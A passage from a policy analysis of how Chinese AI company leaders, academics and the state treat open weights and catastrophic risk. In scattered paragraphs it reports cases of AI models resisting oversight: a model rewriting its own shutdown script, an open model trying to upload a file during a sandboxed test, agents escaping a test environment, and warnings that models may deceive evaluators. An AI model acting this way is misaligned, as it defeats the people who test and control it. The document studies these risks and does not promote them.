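Tsai's speech on 3 November 2026 is close to official policy on two of the tests. The organizers had already made open source the summit's theme, and his argument about fairness resembles Chinese diplomats' promise to develop AI "for good and for all".

But he had defended open source a month earlier in Turin, where no Chinese official had set the theme. The setting seems to have influenced the reasons he gave more than his conclusion.

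Tsai also left out part of the official position. Version 3.0 of the framework, published seven weeks before Wuzhen, includes a warning about the weaknesses of open models. Tsai discussed *anquan* only as data security, so he repeated the state's arguments for open models without its warning. This omission suggests that he was not simply reciting policy, which already had language about managing the risks.

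### Tang's letter and the reported limits on foreign access

Tang defended openness while officials were considering restricting it. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story published in The Straits Times on 8 July, described a month of meetings between officials and technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The commerce ministry led the talks, and the state planning agency took part. Three unnamed people familiar with the talks said the two sides had discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

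Two of the sources said the limits could cover open models as well as closed ones and might apply only to future models. One said officials had also discussed treating leaks or theft of AI technology as national security offenses and restricting who could invest in AI start-ups. Neither the ministry nor the companies answered Reuters' questions.

Reuters could not find out how the limits would work, but pointed to a proposal that Chinese legal experts had made in May. They suggested three levels of control:

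- Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file some information.
- More advanced technology would go through a security review.
- Developers of the most sensitive frontier models could not publish them, or could offer them only inside China.

Tang's letter is dated 11 July, three days after the story. His company had been at the meetings, so he probably knew more than the newspapers had reported. When he wrote that "a few rules" should not be able to take frontier AI away at any moment, he could have been warning Beijing. Popa noticed the awkward timing and suggested that Tang's own government might disagree with him.

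But the words fit an American decision even better. In June, Washington had barred foreigners from Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for every user almost overnight. Tang could criticize that decision openly, and officials considering a similar rule would still understand that the argument applied to them.

By the timing test, Tang was not following policy on foreign access, because officials had not yet settled on one. His phrases about sharing and broad participation resemble official language, but he used them to argue for one side of a debate inside the government. The letter is therefore better evidence of what Tang wants than Tsai's speech is of what Tsai wants, though Tang's company would also have lost foreign customers under the limits.

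The known releases since July suggest that officials did not impose a general ban. Moonshot published Kimi K3, and the Global Times praised it in August. Zhipu later published the full weights of GLM-5.3. In November the state made open source the theme at Wuzhen. These events don't rule out a limit on later models or a private understanding about which models companies should hold back.

Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3 only after security testing, which looks a little like the middle level of the legal experts' proposal. The company may have hoped to show officials that a ban was unnecessary, but there is no direct evidence for this, and the model's hacking ability was reason enough for the delay.

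Limits on foreign access would not necessarily reflect concern about catastrophic risk. According to Reuters' sources, officials were worried about theft, foreign money and the possibility that Washington would use Anthropic's Mythos model to exploit flaws in Chinese software. These are mostly national security concerns. A model available only in China could still escape its operator's control or help a Chinese criminal attack a hospital. Only a complete ban on publishing the weights would also make misuse harder.

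### Zhang's signature on a call for a ban

Zhang's signature in October 2025 is the clearest case of a leader going beyond state policy on catastrophic risk. The second version of the framework had warned about loss of control a month earlier, so the danger was already a permitted subject. But the framework called for companies to manage the risk, while Zhang endorsed a prohibition. Official policy has not adopted his position since. Version 3.0 still puts innovation first, and even *Qiushi* did not call for a slowdown.

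The timing test favors Zhang and Tang even more if we go back to 2024. Zhang signed the Beijing statement that March, six months before the first framework mentioned loss of control. By September 2024 both men had endorsed the statement's red line on self-improving AI, two years before the framework explicitly warned about recursive self-improvement, so they can't have copied the warning from it.

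Still, a chief executive could reasonably conclude that officials would tolerate his signature. In November 2023, China had joined the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments recognized that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Zhang also signed both of his statements alongside Andrew Yao, one of China's most honored scientists.

Zhang's later silence about Amodei's essay may show the limit of that tolerance. In 2025 Beijing had taken no public position on the ban he signed. Zhang and Tang speak more freely on subjects where the state has said little than on those it disputes with the United States. Tang's November 2026 warning that self-improving AI creates new risks for human oversight fits this pattern. It required less independence than his 2024 signature because version 3.0 had already raised the same problem.

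### How influence travels in both directions

The government can reward or punish companies in many ways. After DeepSeek released its R1 model, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi Jinping. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, was not seen at Xi's meeting with private entrepreneurs in February 2025, and Baidu's shares fell sharply that day. Investors evidently thought political favor mattered, whatever the reason for his absence.

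Regulators also have direct power over products. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their models before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. The assessment deals largely with forbidden content, personal data and discrimination, so passing it is weak evidence that a model could not help someone make a pathogen. The requirement applies to public services in China and does not clearly cover a company that only uploads model weights to a foreign website. The state therefore has a more established way to stop a chatbot than an open release, which may be one reason officials discussed new limits in 2026.

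State investors are another source of pressure. Funds belonging to Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Zhipu in 2025, and 01.AI has taken state money from Hangzhou. But local governments usually invest to attract jobs, tax revenue and famous companies. They have little reason to ask for a slower release, so they are more likely to encourage growth than caution.

Companies can use some of the same channels to influence officials. At the commerce ministry's meetings, Alibaba and Zhipu could explain how limits on foreign access would hurt them. Companies also helped to write the safety framework. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists companies, research institutes and two bodies connected to the cyberspace regulator as participants. It doesn't name the companies or describe what they changed.

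Experts carry ideas between companies, universities and the government. Singer and colleagues describe Chinese academics as main channels for policy ideas, and say many of them advise senior Party leaders and bring in knowledge from abroad. They write that a few Chinese scientists began to worry about AI safety in the late 2010s, that international meetings made the subject respectable, and that well-connected experts then set up a government-backed institution for it. Singer and colleagues saw a 2025 speech by Xi as a sign that these experts might be influencing the leadership.

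Zhipu has unusually good access to this network because it grew out of Tsinghua University, which Singer and colleagues call the center of China's AI safety association. Tang is a professor there. Baidu and Alibaba have more experience with regulators, but not the same connection to the academics who warn about catastrophe.

A successful product can also change policy. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Chinese leaders increasingly treated AI as a source of economic growth, according to Singer and colleagues. R1 also strengthened the case for open source without Liang having to make a speech about it, because it showed that a Chinese company could become famous around the world by giving a model away.

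### Do the companies follow Beijing or help shape its policy?

The main reason to think companies follow Beijing is the state's power over them. It can refuse to register a service, stop a share sale or keep an executive from traveling, and company leaders have seen what happened to Jack Ma. Their public behavior is often consistent with this explanation, as when they praised open source at Wuzhen and stayed silent about Amodei's essay.

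If the leaders were repeating official policy, however, they would talk about loss of control much more than they do. Xi has spoken of keeping AI under human control, the framework describes models that resist shutdown, and a Party journal has published a warning about human survival. Wu could safely have quoted Xi if he had wanted to please officials. Instead, he described self-improving AI at Alibaba's September 2026 conference without mentioning any danger, eight days after version 3.0 of the framework came out.

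The opposite view is that companies help make the policy they later appear to follow. They supply much of the technical knowledge, take part in drafting, and create situations that officials have to deal with, such as thousands of foreign companies already using an open model. The industry alliance's early pledges also prepared the way for binding rules. On this view, Tang's letter is one side's argument in a negotiation.

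But taking part in drafting doesn't prove influence. The framework contains criticism of open models that Zhipu and Alibaba are unlikely to have wanted, and regulators may invite companies mainly to check whether a rule is practical. Singer and colleagues give the clearest evidence of outsiders shaping policy on catastrophic risk, but the outsiders they describe are academics and former officials, not chief executives.

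State policy therefore explains the leaders' choice of words and occasions better than it explains their views on danger. Beijing has allowed them to discuss loss of control and given them terms for it. But Zhang and Tang spoke about it before it appeared in the framework, and Li and Wu have said little about it since. Both groups work under the same government, so state policy can't explain the difference between them.

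## How much do commercial interests explain?

The six companies work under the same government but get their money in different ways. Alibaba and Baidu sell cloud computing, Zhipu and MiniMax sell access to their own models, 01.AI adapts models that others have built, and a hedge fund's profits funded DeepSeek until 2026. If commercial interests explain what the companies' leaders say and publish, it should vary with how each company gets its money.

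### A rule that can fail

At a panel in Beijing in March 2024, Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, repeated a commercial rule proposed by Harry Shum, a former head of AI at Microsoft. Li said the best company "will definitely not open source", and neither will the second-best if it wants to compete for first place. He said the third and fourth might, to gain an advantage (*Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?*, translated by Bit Wise for ChinaTalk, 2024).

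A company with the best model can charge a high price because customers can't get anything as good elsewhere. A company in fourth place gives up little revenue by publishing its weights, and it gains users and publicity. As it catches up, publishing means giving up more revenue, so we would expect it to stop at some point. We would also expect its leaders to praise openness while they are behind and start warning about open weights once they have a lead to protect.

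The rule can be tested only if "best" has a fixed meaning, because anyone who switches between a world ranking and a Chinese one can explain every release after the fact. All six companies trail the leading American labs, so they should all publish their strongest models if the ranking is worldwide. If the ranking covers only China, the leaders should keep theirs closed.

### Which of their best models are open?

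| Company | Market position | Strongest models in late 2026 | What changed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Large cloud business; near the top of some coding tests | Qwen4-Max closed, a smaller Qwen4 model open | Top models closed from January 2025, one opened in August 2026, closed again in November |
| Zhipu | Level with the best open models in August 2026 | GLM-5.3 open, after a delay for safety tests | Flagship closed in 2024, open from July 2025 |
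| DeepSeek | World-famous since R1 | Open, mostly under the MIT license | Wrote down conditions for withholding weights in December 2026 |
| MiniMax | Small, with large losses | M4 available only as a service, weights promised | First published weights in January 2025 |
| Baidu | Behind in spending, by Robin Li's own account | Ernie 5.0, closed at its launch in November 2025 | Ernie 4.5 opened in June 2025 |
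| 01.AI | No longer trains frontier models | None of its own | Opened its first large model in November 2023, kept a stronger one closed in May 2024 |

Neither ranking accounts for every company in the table. Baidu trails but keeps its best model closed, and DeepSeek published R1 when it was the best model in China. 01.AI fits the rule better, since it gave away Yi-34B when hardly anyone knew the company and later sold the stronger Yi-Large only as a service.

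Zhipu moved in the opposite direction, keeping GLM-4 closed in 2024 and opening GLM-4.5 in July 2025. By August 2026 its GLM-5.3 scored 60 on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as Kimi K3, which had been the best open model until then. If rank among Chinese companies explained openness, Zhipu should have become less open as it rose.

Competition from free models explains Zhipu's behavior better than its rank does. After DeepSeek released R1 for free in January 2025, a Chinese company that wanted to charge for a closed model had to offer something better. The same pressure explains Robin Li's reversal at Baidu. But MiniMax first published weights a few days before R1 came out, so R1 can't explain that decision.

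### Alibaba's free models and paid computers

Alibaba can earn money from the Qwen models it gives away because developers need computers to run them, and renting those from Alibaba's cloud is an obvious choice. The company has a lot of AI spending to recover. Constantin reports that it puts about $25 billion a year from online shopping into AI, and that this spending had cut its quarterly profit by 75%.

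Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, also doubts that selling models alone will stay profitable. According to Ye, he said in Paris in June 2026 that "pure model companies" seemed to capture much of the value but that "over time, that may not be the case". A company that believes this loses little by giving its models away, and doing so hurts competitors that sell only models.

This strategy works best with small models. If Alibaba publishes a very large model, other cloud companies can host it and undercut Alibaba's own service. We would therefore expect Alibaba to publish its small models and keep its largest closed, which it did for a year and a half. The DeepLearning.AI article *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reported that Alibaba had offered Max, its most capable line, only as a service since January 2025. In the newsletter AI Central, Jordamøn (2026) described three closed releases within three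 days that spring. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* noted that Alibaba also began charging for its coding tool, Qwen Code.

In August 2026 Alibaba broke the pattern by publishing the weights of Qwen3.8-Max within a week of its launch. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 a few weeks earlier. The free version of Qwen3.8-Max handled only text, while the paid one also accepted images and video. The license was generous to small users, but companies that earned more than $50 million a year from hosting the model, or from coding assistants built on it, needed separate permission.

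These terms are good evidence of a commercial motive. They restrict Alibaba's largest potential competitors, whereas a company worried about misuse would check everyone who downloads the weights, regardless of revenue.

Alibaba again kept its flagship model closed when it launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November. Less than two weeks earlier, Tsai had told the Wuzhen summit that only open source can make AI widespread. Alibaba did promise smaller open versions, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). By 4 December it had published one with 35 billion parameters, under a license that allows commercial use (TechNode, *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context*, 2026).

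A lead over its competitors doesn't explain why Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that the model scored 75.7 on one coding test, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 74.2, but 48.5 on another, well behind both Opus 5.5 at 59.6 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 at 67.2. Free competitors such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were also still available. Alibaba may have needed publicity when it released open weights in August and revenue when it withheld them in November, but an explanation flexible enough to fit both decisions would not have predicted either.

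Safety is another possible reason. In October the Canadian company Cohere said that an open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test. Alibaba removed training data that would have improved Qwen4-Max's attack skills and added training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. *Alibaba представляє нову флагманську модель штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of Bloomberg's story, linked the new measures to a series of incidents that raised concern about open models.

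However, Alibaba is not known to have given safety as its reason for keeping the weights closed. It had also withheld the weights of every Max model before Qwen3.8-Max, long before the October incident. Its wish to sell its best model is the more likely explanation, though safety may have been a further reason.

### What Zhipu and MiniMax sold to investors

Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong within a day of each other in January 2026. Zhipu raised about HK$4.9 billion after costs, according to 字母榜, and by the end of June it had spent more than 93% of the money. It spent 3.18 billion yuan on research in 2025, more than four times its revenue, National Business Daily reported. At this rate of spending, Zhipu has to keep persuading investors to give it more money.

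Zhipu and MiniMax each published a prospectus, which lists the risks of the business for investors. Zhipu's covered its place on the US Entity List, which the company said did not materially harm it. MiniMax's covered the copyright suit that Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery had filed over its video generator. A prospectus includes such risks because they could hurt shareholders. It would include an AI catastrophe mainly because of the bans, lawsuits and lost sales that might follow, so it is a poor guide to whether a chief executive fears that humans could lose control of AI.

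Zhipu's prospectus shows that about 85% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 came from installing models on customers' own systems. Releasing a model's weights for free advertises that service and loses Zhipu few sales. By 2026, however, much of Zhipu's growth came from selling access to its models over the internet, where anyone who hosts its free weights competes with it.

In June, Zhipu published GLM-5.2 under a license that lets competitors sell the model. If revenue alone had decided the matter, the company should have become less open as its business changed. But it did benefit from the release. *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source* (Chang, 2026) reports that its shares soared, and describes the release as part of a Chinese effort to win users put off by rising American prices. The same day, Zhipu also released ZCode 3.0, a coding tool built around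 the model, so the attention helped its own products.

### The July letters and the share sales

The letters that Tang Jie and Yan Junjie wrote to their staff in July 2026 followed several days of important financial news:

| Date | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July | Early investors may sell about 5.8% of the company; the price rises by more than 13% | |
| 9 July | Announces a sale of new shares worth about HK$31.4 billion after costs | Early investors may sell about 49% of the company; the price falls by 18%; that evening it starts raising about HK$16 billion |
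| 10 July | | The price falls by nearly 10%; Yan's letter |
| 11 July | Tang's letter | |

Zhipu sold the new shares at HK$1,588, almost 14 times the January price. The sale of a little over 4% of the company raised more than six times as much as its stock market debut. Zhipu's share price rose by more than 20% at one point that day, although selling new shares at a discount usually pushes the price down.

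Zhipu has to spend the money from its share sale by the end of 2027, which falls within the letter's two-year plan, so the sale helps explain the letter's timing and ambition. Investors who valued Zhipu at about a thousand times its 2025 revenue were betting on AGI, so they had little reason to object when Tang put research ahead of short-term revenue. The share sale explains his safety pledge less well, because those investors had not publicly asked for one.

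Yan's letter, "Toward the End of the Sky" (向天空尽头), came the day after MiniMax began raising money from investors as its share price collapsed. The company sought about HK$9.5 billion from new shares and HK$6.5 billion from interest-free bonds that holders can exchange for shares. It planned to spend 80% of the total on computing infrastructure and model development. By giving up his pay, Yan reassured both new investors and employees whose shares had lost value.

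Yan's clearest promise about openness was to put personal shares equal to 1% of MiniMax into a fund for open-source communities. The shares were worth about HK$840 million that weekend, and roughly half as much by early December. The gift would cost Yan a lot, but it could also benefit MiniMax, since outside developers improve its models and bring in users. He had argued for open weights in January 2025, long before the share price fell, so the pledge was probably more than a response to the fall. But it doesn't oblige MiniMax to publish its best model.

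MiniMax released its next flagship, M4, as a paid service on 3 December. TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026) reports that the company plans to publish the weights after internal and outside safety evaluations, which it hopes to finish within weeks. In October, it had published the weights of a smaller model, M3.1 Flash, according to TechNode's *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model* (2026).

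MiniMax claims that M4 is at the frontier of both Chinese and open models. Its shares rose by as much as 48% the day after the launch, according to 财新网's *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026). MiniMax had not yet released the weights. Delaying them gives the company a few weeks without competition from other hosts, but a careful developer would also delay them. If MiniMax publishes the test results along with the weights, the safety explanation for the delay will be much more convincing.

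### DeepSeek's new rule

DeepSeek's written policy on severe risks raises the same problem of mixed motives. In a summary of the policy published on 3 December, the company set conditions for withholding a model's weights for the first time. This qualifies what Liang Wenfeng reportedly told investors in May, that even DeepSeek's strongest model would be open. By the next day the file had disappeared from the company's website, according to the news site Guancha (观察者网, *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源*, 2026), so it is unclear whether DeepSeek will keep the policy in this form.

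The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek would test every model it wants to publish without the filters that protect its own service, then compare the results with those of other companies' models. Suppose the strongest open model completes 60 of 100 tasks in a hacking test and the best closed model completes 80. The numbers are invented, but the rules would work like this:

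| Level | Condition | Example score | When DeepSeek may publish the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | 50 | After a routine safety assessment |
| L2 | At least as capable as the strongest open model, but below the frontier | 70 | After a further analysis against red lines |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | 85 | Only if that analysis shows a sufficient safety margin |

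An ethics committee of at least seven people must approve the release of weights at L2 and above, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. Its members come from management, safety, legal, product and other teams.

DeepSeek would thus be freer to publish when it is behind than when it leads, much as Shum's rule predicts for a company that cares only about money. But this also makes sense for safety, because a release adds little danger if people can already download a more capable model.

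The comparison has a weakness as a safety rule. If a competitor publishes a dangerous model, the threshold for L2 rises, and DeepSeek could then publish one almost as dangerous after only a routine assessment.

DeepSeek now has both safety and commercial reasons to make similar decisions, so outsiders can't infer its motive just from whether it publishes a model. The policy requires separate approvals for online service and for open weights, so DeepSeek could sell access to a model while withholding its weights. If it did this without explaining what the tests had found, outsiders would naturally suspect a commercial motive.

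The timing fits both explanations. DeepSeek took its first outside investment, 50 billion yuan, in June, and new shareholders may want more revenue. But the policy also came roughly a week after Concordia AI, which worked with Zhipu on its framework, published a test of a DeepSeek model. The model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the service's filters and in 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The result gave DeepSeek a specific reason to treat open weights more cautiously than its own service.

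### What business does not explain

Commercial interests alone don't easily explain DeepSeek's early history. 字母榜 reports that the company refused outside investment and made little effort to earn money for almost three years. Yet it published its models throughout that time. Liang did gain talented recruits, which a company can value as much as revenue. But if recruits, reputation and goodwill all count as commercial interests, then commercial interests can explain almost anything a company does.

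Commercial interests explain what leaders say about catastrophic risk less well than what they say about open weights. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in the same week, and both lose a great deal of money, compete for many of the same developers and publish most of their models. Yet Zhipu's Zhang Peng and Tang have repeatedly warned about extreme dangers, while MiniMax's Yan is not known to have done so. Zhipu has sold mainly to institutions that may care about safety, whereas MiniMax has relied more on consumer apps. This difference might explain some reassuring language from Zhipu, but not support for a ban on superintelligence.

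Zhang risked putting investors off by signing the call for that ban so soon before the listing. The signature did little harm in the end, since Zhipu's shares rose to many times their offer price, but Zhang could not have known in October 2025 that they would.

The companies' defenders can reply that a profitable policy may still be a good one. DeepSeek's December policy summary defends open weights on much the same grounds as Tang and Tsai. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who sat on the 2024 panel with Li Hang, thought companies could make basic research open and earn money from products. On this view, Alibaba can sincerely believe in open models while charging for its best one.

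This is a fair defense of the companies' sincerity, and a commercial motive doesn't make their arguments for openness wrong. But the defense is little help to a European company that followed the advice Tsai gave in Turin and then found that Alibaba's next flagship model was closed.

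## Do the company leaders agree with China's safety academics?

Zhipu's leaders have warned of extreme danger and MiniMax's have not. One possible reason is that Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University, where several of China's best-known safety academics work. Safety academics are university and institute researchers who work on or speak about severe AI risks. If these academics have shaped what company leaders say, the leaders closest to them should sound most like them. But the academics disagree with one another, so it matters which of them a leader sounds like.

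### Warnings of extinction and loss of control

Andrew Yao heads Tsinghua's College of AI and is the only person in China to have won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor. "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people," he said in June 2025, and he called for attention to "existential risks". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) includes the remark. MIRI, an American research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, was looking for encouraging statements, so its collection shows how strongly some Chinese experts have spoken but not how many agree with them.

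Deception matters because developers judge a model's safety partly by how it behaves in tests. An unsafe model would pass if it recognized a test and behaved well until the test was over. Yao and other scientists discussed this problem at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025. They concluded that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They called for mandatory safety tests, monitoring before and after release, and red lines that outsiders can verify. On 26 July, also in Shanghai, Yan Junjie of MiniMax gave his speech on why nobody would monopolize AI.

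Zeng Yi (or Yi Zeng) of the Chinese Academy of Sciences helped grade AI companies for the Future of Life Institute. He has warned of human extinction since at least July 2023, when he told the UN Security Council that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind". In March 2024 he said superintelligence would see humans as humans see ants. On 29 April 2026, in a discussion with US Senator Bernie Sanders, he said there was no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk.

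Some of these remarks were meant for foreigners, but Zeng made much the same case to a commentator from the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, which makes them harder to dismiss as diplomacy. China Daily published excerpts in English in February 2026 as *Superintelligence development*. Developers now teach models human values largely by having people rate the models' answers, and Zeng expects this method to fail with superintelligence. He hopes that such a system could develop empathy and altruism by itself. Yao's warning about deception is a problem for this idea, because a system intelligent enough to develop these traits could also fake them. Zeng's practical advice is more convincing. He wants developers to put safety first, even if that may reduce a model's abilities, and thinks it "better to slow down a bit".

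Zhang Ya-Qin, a Tsinghua professor and former president of Baidu, convened the first IDAIS meeting near Oxford in October 2023 with Yao and two Western scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. He signed the statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice. The Oxford signatories called for coordinated global action to keep uncontrolled frontier AI from "posing unacceptable risks to humanity". By signing, Zhang Ya-Qin sided with those who warn of catastrophe, though joint statements show less about his own reasoning than Zeng's interviews show about Zeng's.

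Huang Tiejun's position is less clear. He chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed research laboratory, and was writing about a machine "superbrain" as early as 2015. He signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause and the Beijing red lines in 2024. But Logogram's newsletter post *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* reports that in a mid-2025 interview he said people should build stronger shields rather than dull a spear for fear that it is too sharp. Huang gave no sign of having changed his mind about the pause.

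Alibaba's Fu Hongyu reasoned similarly when he recommended better cyber defenses. These defenses help much less if the AI system resists correction, since its developer may be relying on the same system to build them. Logogram also notes that Huang's academy has produced little safety research, although he has called for spending as much on responding to risks as on development.

### Safety as part of building AI

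Zhou Bowen, who directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, says more about how to build superintelligence than about whether it should exist. He proposes an "AI-45° Law", under which each gain in capability should come with an equal gain in safety. The name refers to the 45-degree line that progress would follow on a graph with capability on one axis and safety on the other.

Zhou and his colleagues arrange safety methods in three layers. Methods in the bottom layer, such as training on examples of good behavior, make a model roughly follow human wishes. Those in the middle layer let people intervene in the system and control it more precisely. In the top layer, the model reflects on its own actions and keeps improving its understanding of human values. Logogram points out that some of these methods, including mechanistic interpretability, are research goals nobody has yet achieved.

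The law is also hard to apply because there is no common scale for capability and safety. If a new model completes twice as many hacking tasks as the previous one and refuses twice as many harmful requests, its developer could say that safety has kept up, even if the model has also become better at hiding its intentions.

Tang Jie's letter of July 2026 is closer to Zhou's position than to Yao's or Zeng's. Tang wanted research on controlling superintelligence to advance in step with superintelligence itself, which is roughly Zhou's 45-degree line. He also rejected adding safety "patches" to a finished model, much as Zhou wants AI to be built safe from the start. Tang may not have got these ideas from Zhou, since Western researchers have proposed them too.

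Tang and Zhou also share a weakness. Tang described no method for building ethics into a model, and Logogram found that SafeWork-R1, a model from Zhou's laboratory, was not trained in an obviously different way from other leading models. Zhou has still done more than Tang to support his words, because his laboratory produces some of China's best research on testing models for dangerous abilities.

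Xue Lan leads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and advises China's State Council. His recent remarks on safety are mostly about who should check AI systems and under what rules. In the April 2026 discussion with Sanders, he said that the many regional and bilateral agreements on AI were "fragmented and not as effective as they should be". He also signed the Beijing and Venice statements, so he accepts that the risks may be extreme.

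### The Hong Kong forum of 2 December 2026

The disagreement became public at a forum that the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology hosted with Tsinghua and the National University of Singapore. Harry Shum, who chairs the Hong Kong university's council, is the former Microsoft executive whose rule is that the best AI company will never publish its models. He opened the forum by saying that the question about AI had moved from what it can do to what it should do, Xinhua reported. He wanted general principles turned into laws, clear responsibilities and practical standards.

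Two days earlier, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had published essays about the pace of AI and disclosed that their companies had slowed some internal work. The South China Morning Post reported how a panel of senior Chinese experts responded, and Kanchwala summarized the newspaper's article.

Gao Wen gave the bluntest answer: "Development is paramount." Gao directs Peng Cheng Laboratory, a research center in Shenzhen, and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him more fully, opposing restrictions "that hinder AI development simply because of one concern or another". But he made an exception for systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals.

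That exception could cover much of what Chinese companies are now building. Zhipu plans to let AI restructure its own code in a sandbox, and Alibaba is exploring recursive self-improvement. If "design limits" means a system's original abilities, Gao's rule would restrict both companies, because self-improvement is meant to exceed those abilities. If it means the limits on what people have authorized, both could continue as long as humans approved each change. The second meaning is more likely, since Gao was arguing against broad restrictions. It is also close to the Beijing red line that Zhang Peng and Tang have endorsed.

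Xue, who moderated the panel, warned of a problem with any such rule: the companies behind the leading models may not know in advance when a model will exceed the limits they have set for it. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke out of their test environment during an ordinary evaluation. A regulator who restricted only systems already known to exceed their limits would have left those agents unrestricted until they escaped. Gao's targeted approach therefore needs either wide safety margins or much better tests than today's.

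Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, thought that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, not powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation, and called for mandatory reporting of incidents.

The comparison with aviation partly supports the people Gong was arguing against. A manufacturer cannot put passengers on a new type of airliner until regulators have certified it, which often takes years, so safety rules do limit how fast aviation develops. Regulators can also ground every aircraft of one type after a crash, whereas nobody can withdraw an AI model that thousands of people have already downloaded. The company that releases a model first also often gains an advantage in the market.

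Gong's proposal on incidents is more useful. He wants China and the United States to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report to each other. Such an agreement would make the incident channel the two governments announced in September much more practical.

His remark about vested interests applies to some academics too, though such interests don't make them wrong. Gao's laboratory develops large AI models. On the other side, Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, one of the founders of Chinese AI research, has long warned that neural networks are hard to control. He is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products.

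### Where the two groups agree and differ

| Question | Academics | Company leaders with a known answer | Leaders with no known answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is human extinction possible? | Zeng says yes; Yao warns of existential risk | Zhang Peng and Tang have signed warnings of catastrophe; Kai-Fu Lee warned about autonomous weapons in 2021 | Li, Wu, Tsai, Liang, Yan |
| Should superintelligence be barred for now? | Yao signed the call for a ban; Zeng would slow down; Gao would restrict only certain systems | Zhang signed the call; Tang and Wu are working toward superintelligence | Li, Tsai, Liang, Yan, Lee |
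| Are open weights safe enough? | Several praise open source; Zeng and colleagues want better safeguards | Tang says openness makes AI safer | The others defend or use open weights without saying when they become too dangerous |
| Should China join a slowdown? | Gao and Gong reject the American calls; Zeng favors slower work on superintelligence | None | All |

Zhang's and Tang's views on extinction are closest to those of the academics, which is unsurprising because they signed texts that the academics helped to write. Kai-Fu Lee warned about armed drones, not AI that escapes control.

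Company leaders and academics are each divided over whether to ban superintelligence. Yao and Zhang signed the same call for a ban, while Gao and Tang would both allow development to continue under certain conditions. Eddie Wu, who welcomes self-improving AI, differs most from the academics who warn of danger.

Company leaders and academics disagree less about open weights, partly because several academics treat them as a matter of international fairness. According to China Daily's *Chinese AI expert urges focus on global impact over AI rivalry*, Wang Jian, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, argued in March 2026 that the question should be which country's AI contributes more to the world, and that China could do well through open source. Wang also founded Alibaba's cloud business, which helps explain why his view resembles Joe Tsai's. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US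 cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Zhou Bo, a researcher at Tsinghua's security center, likewise praised open source for helping poorer countries.

None of these arguments explains what to do about a dangerous model that can't be recalled after release. Company leaders also face little outside pressure to solve this problem. In July 2026 they said the government was not pressing them to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of that year's World AI Conference. The best Chinese answers so far are in documents that no chief executive has signed, such as the framework Zhipu's staff wrote with Concordia AI.

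No leader of the six companies has said anything about a slowdown that can be compared with the academics' views. Zeng's February remarks were about superintelligence and came seven months before Dario Amodei's proposal, so they don't show that Zeng supports it. Other Chinese experts were hostile to the proposal. In Qi (2026), *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, a Global Times article, they described the American debate as a shared effort to contain China.

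The two groups could most easily agree on reporting accidents. In 2024, Tang signed the Venice statement, which called for experts and safety authorities to establish incident reporting and contingency plans, according to the text in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Two years later, Gong asked for mandatory reports, although he opposes letting company heads slow AI down. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua counts losing control of AI agents among the risks China and the United States share, and he wants the two governments to clarify which incidents require notification. A company leader could support such reporting without taking a position on Amodei's essay.

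### How the academics and companies are connected

Zhipu has the closest academic ties. Tang is a professor of computer science at Tsinghua, and he once led the Wudao language-model project at the academy that Huang now chairs. Because he is an academic as well as a company leader, his signatures are weak evidence that academics persuaded a businessman.

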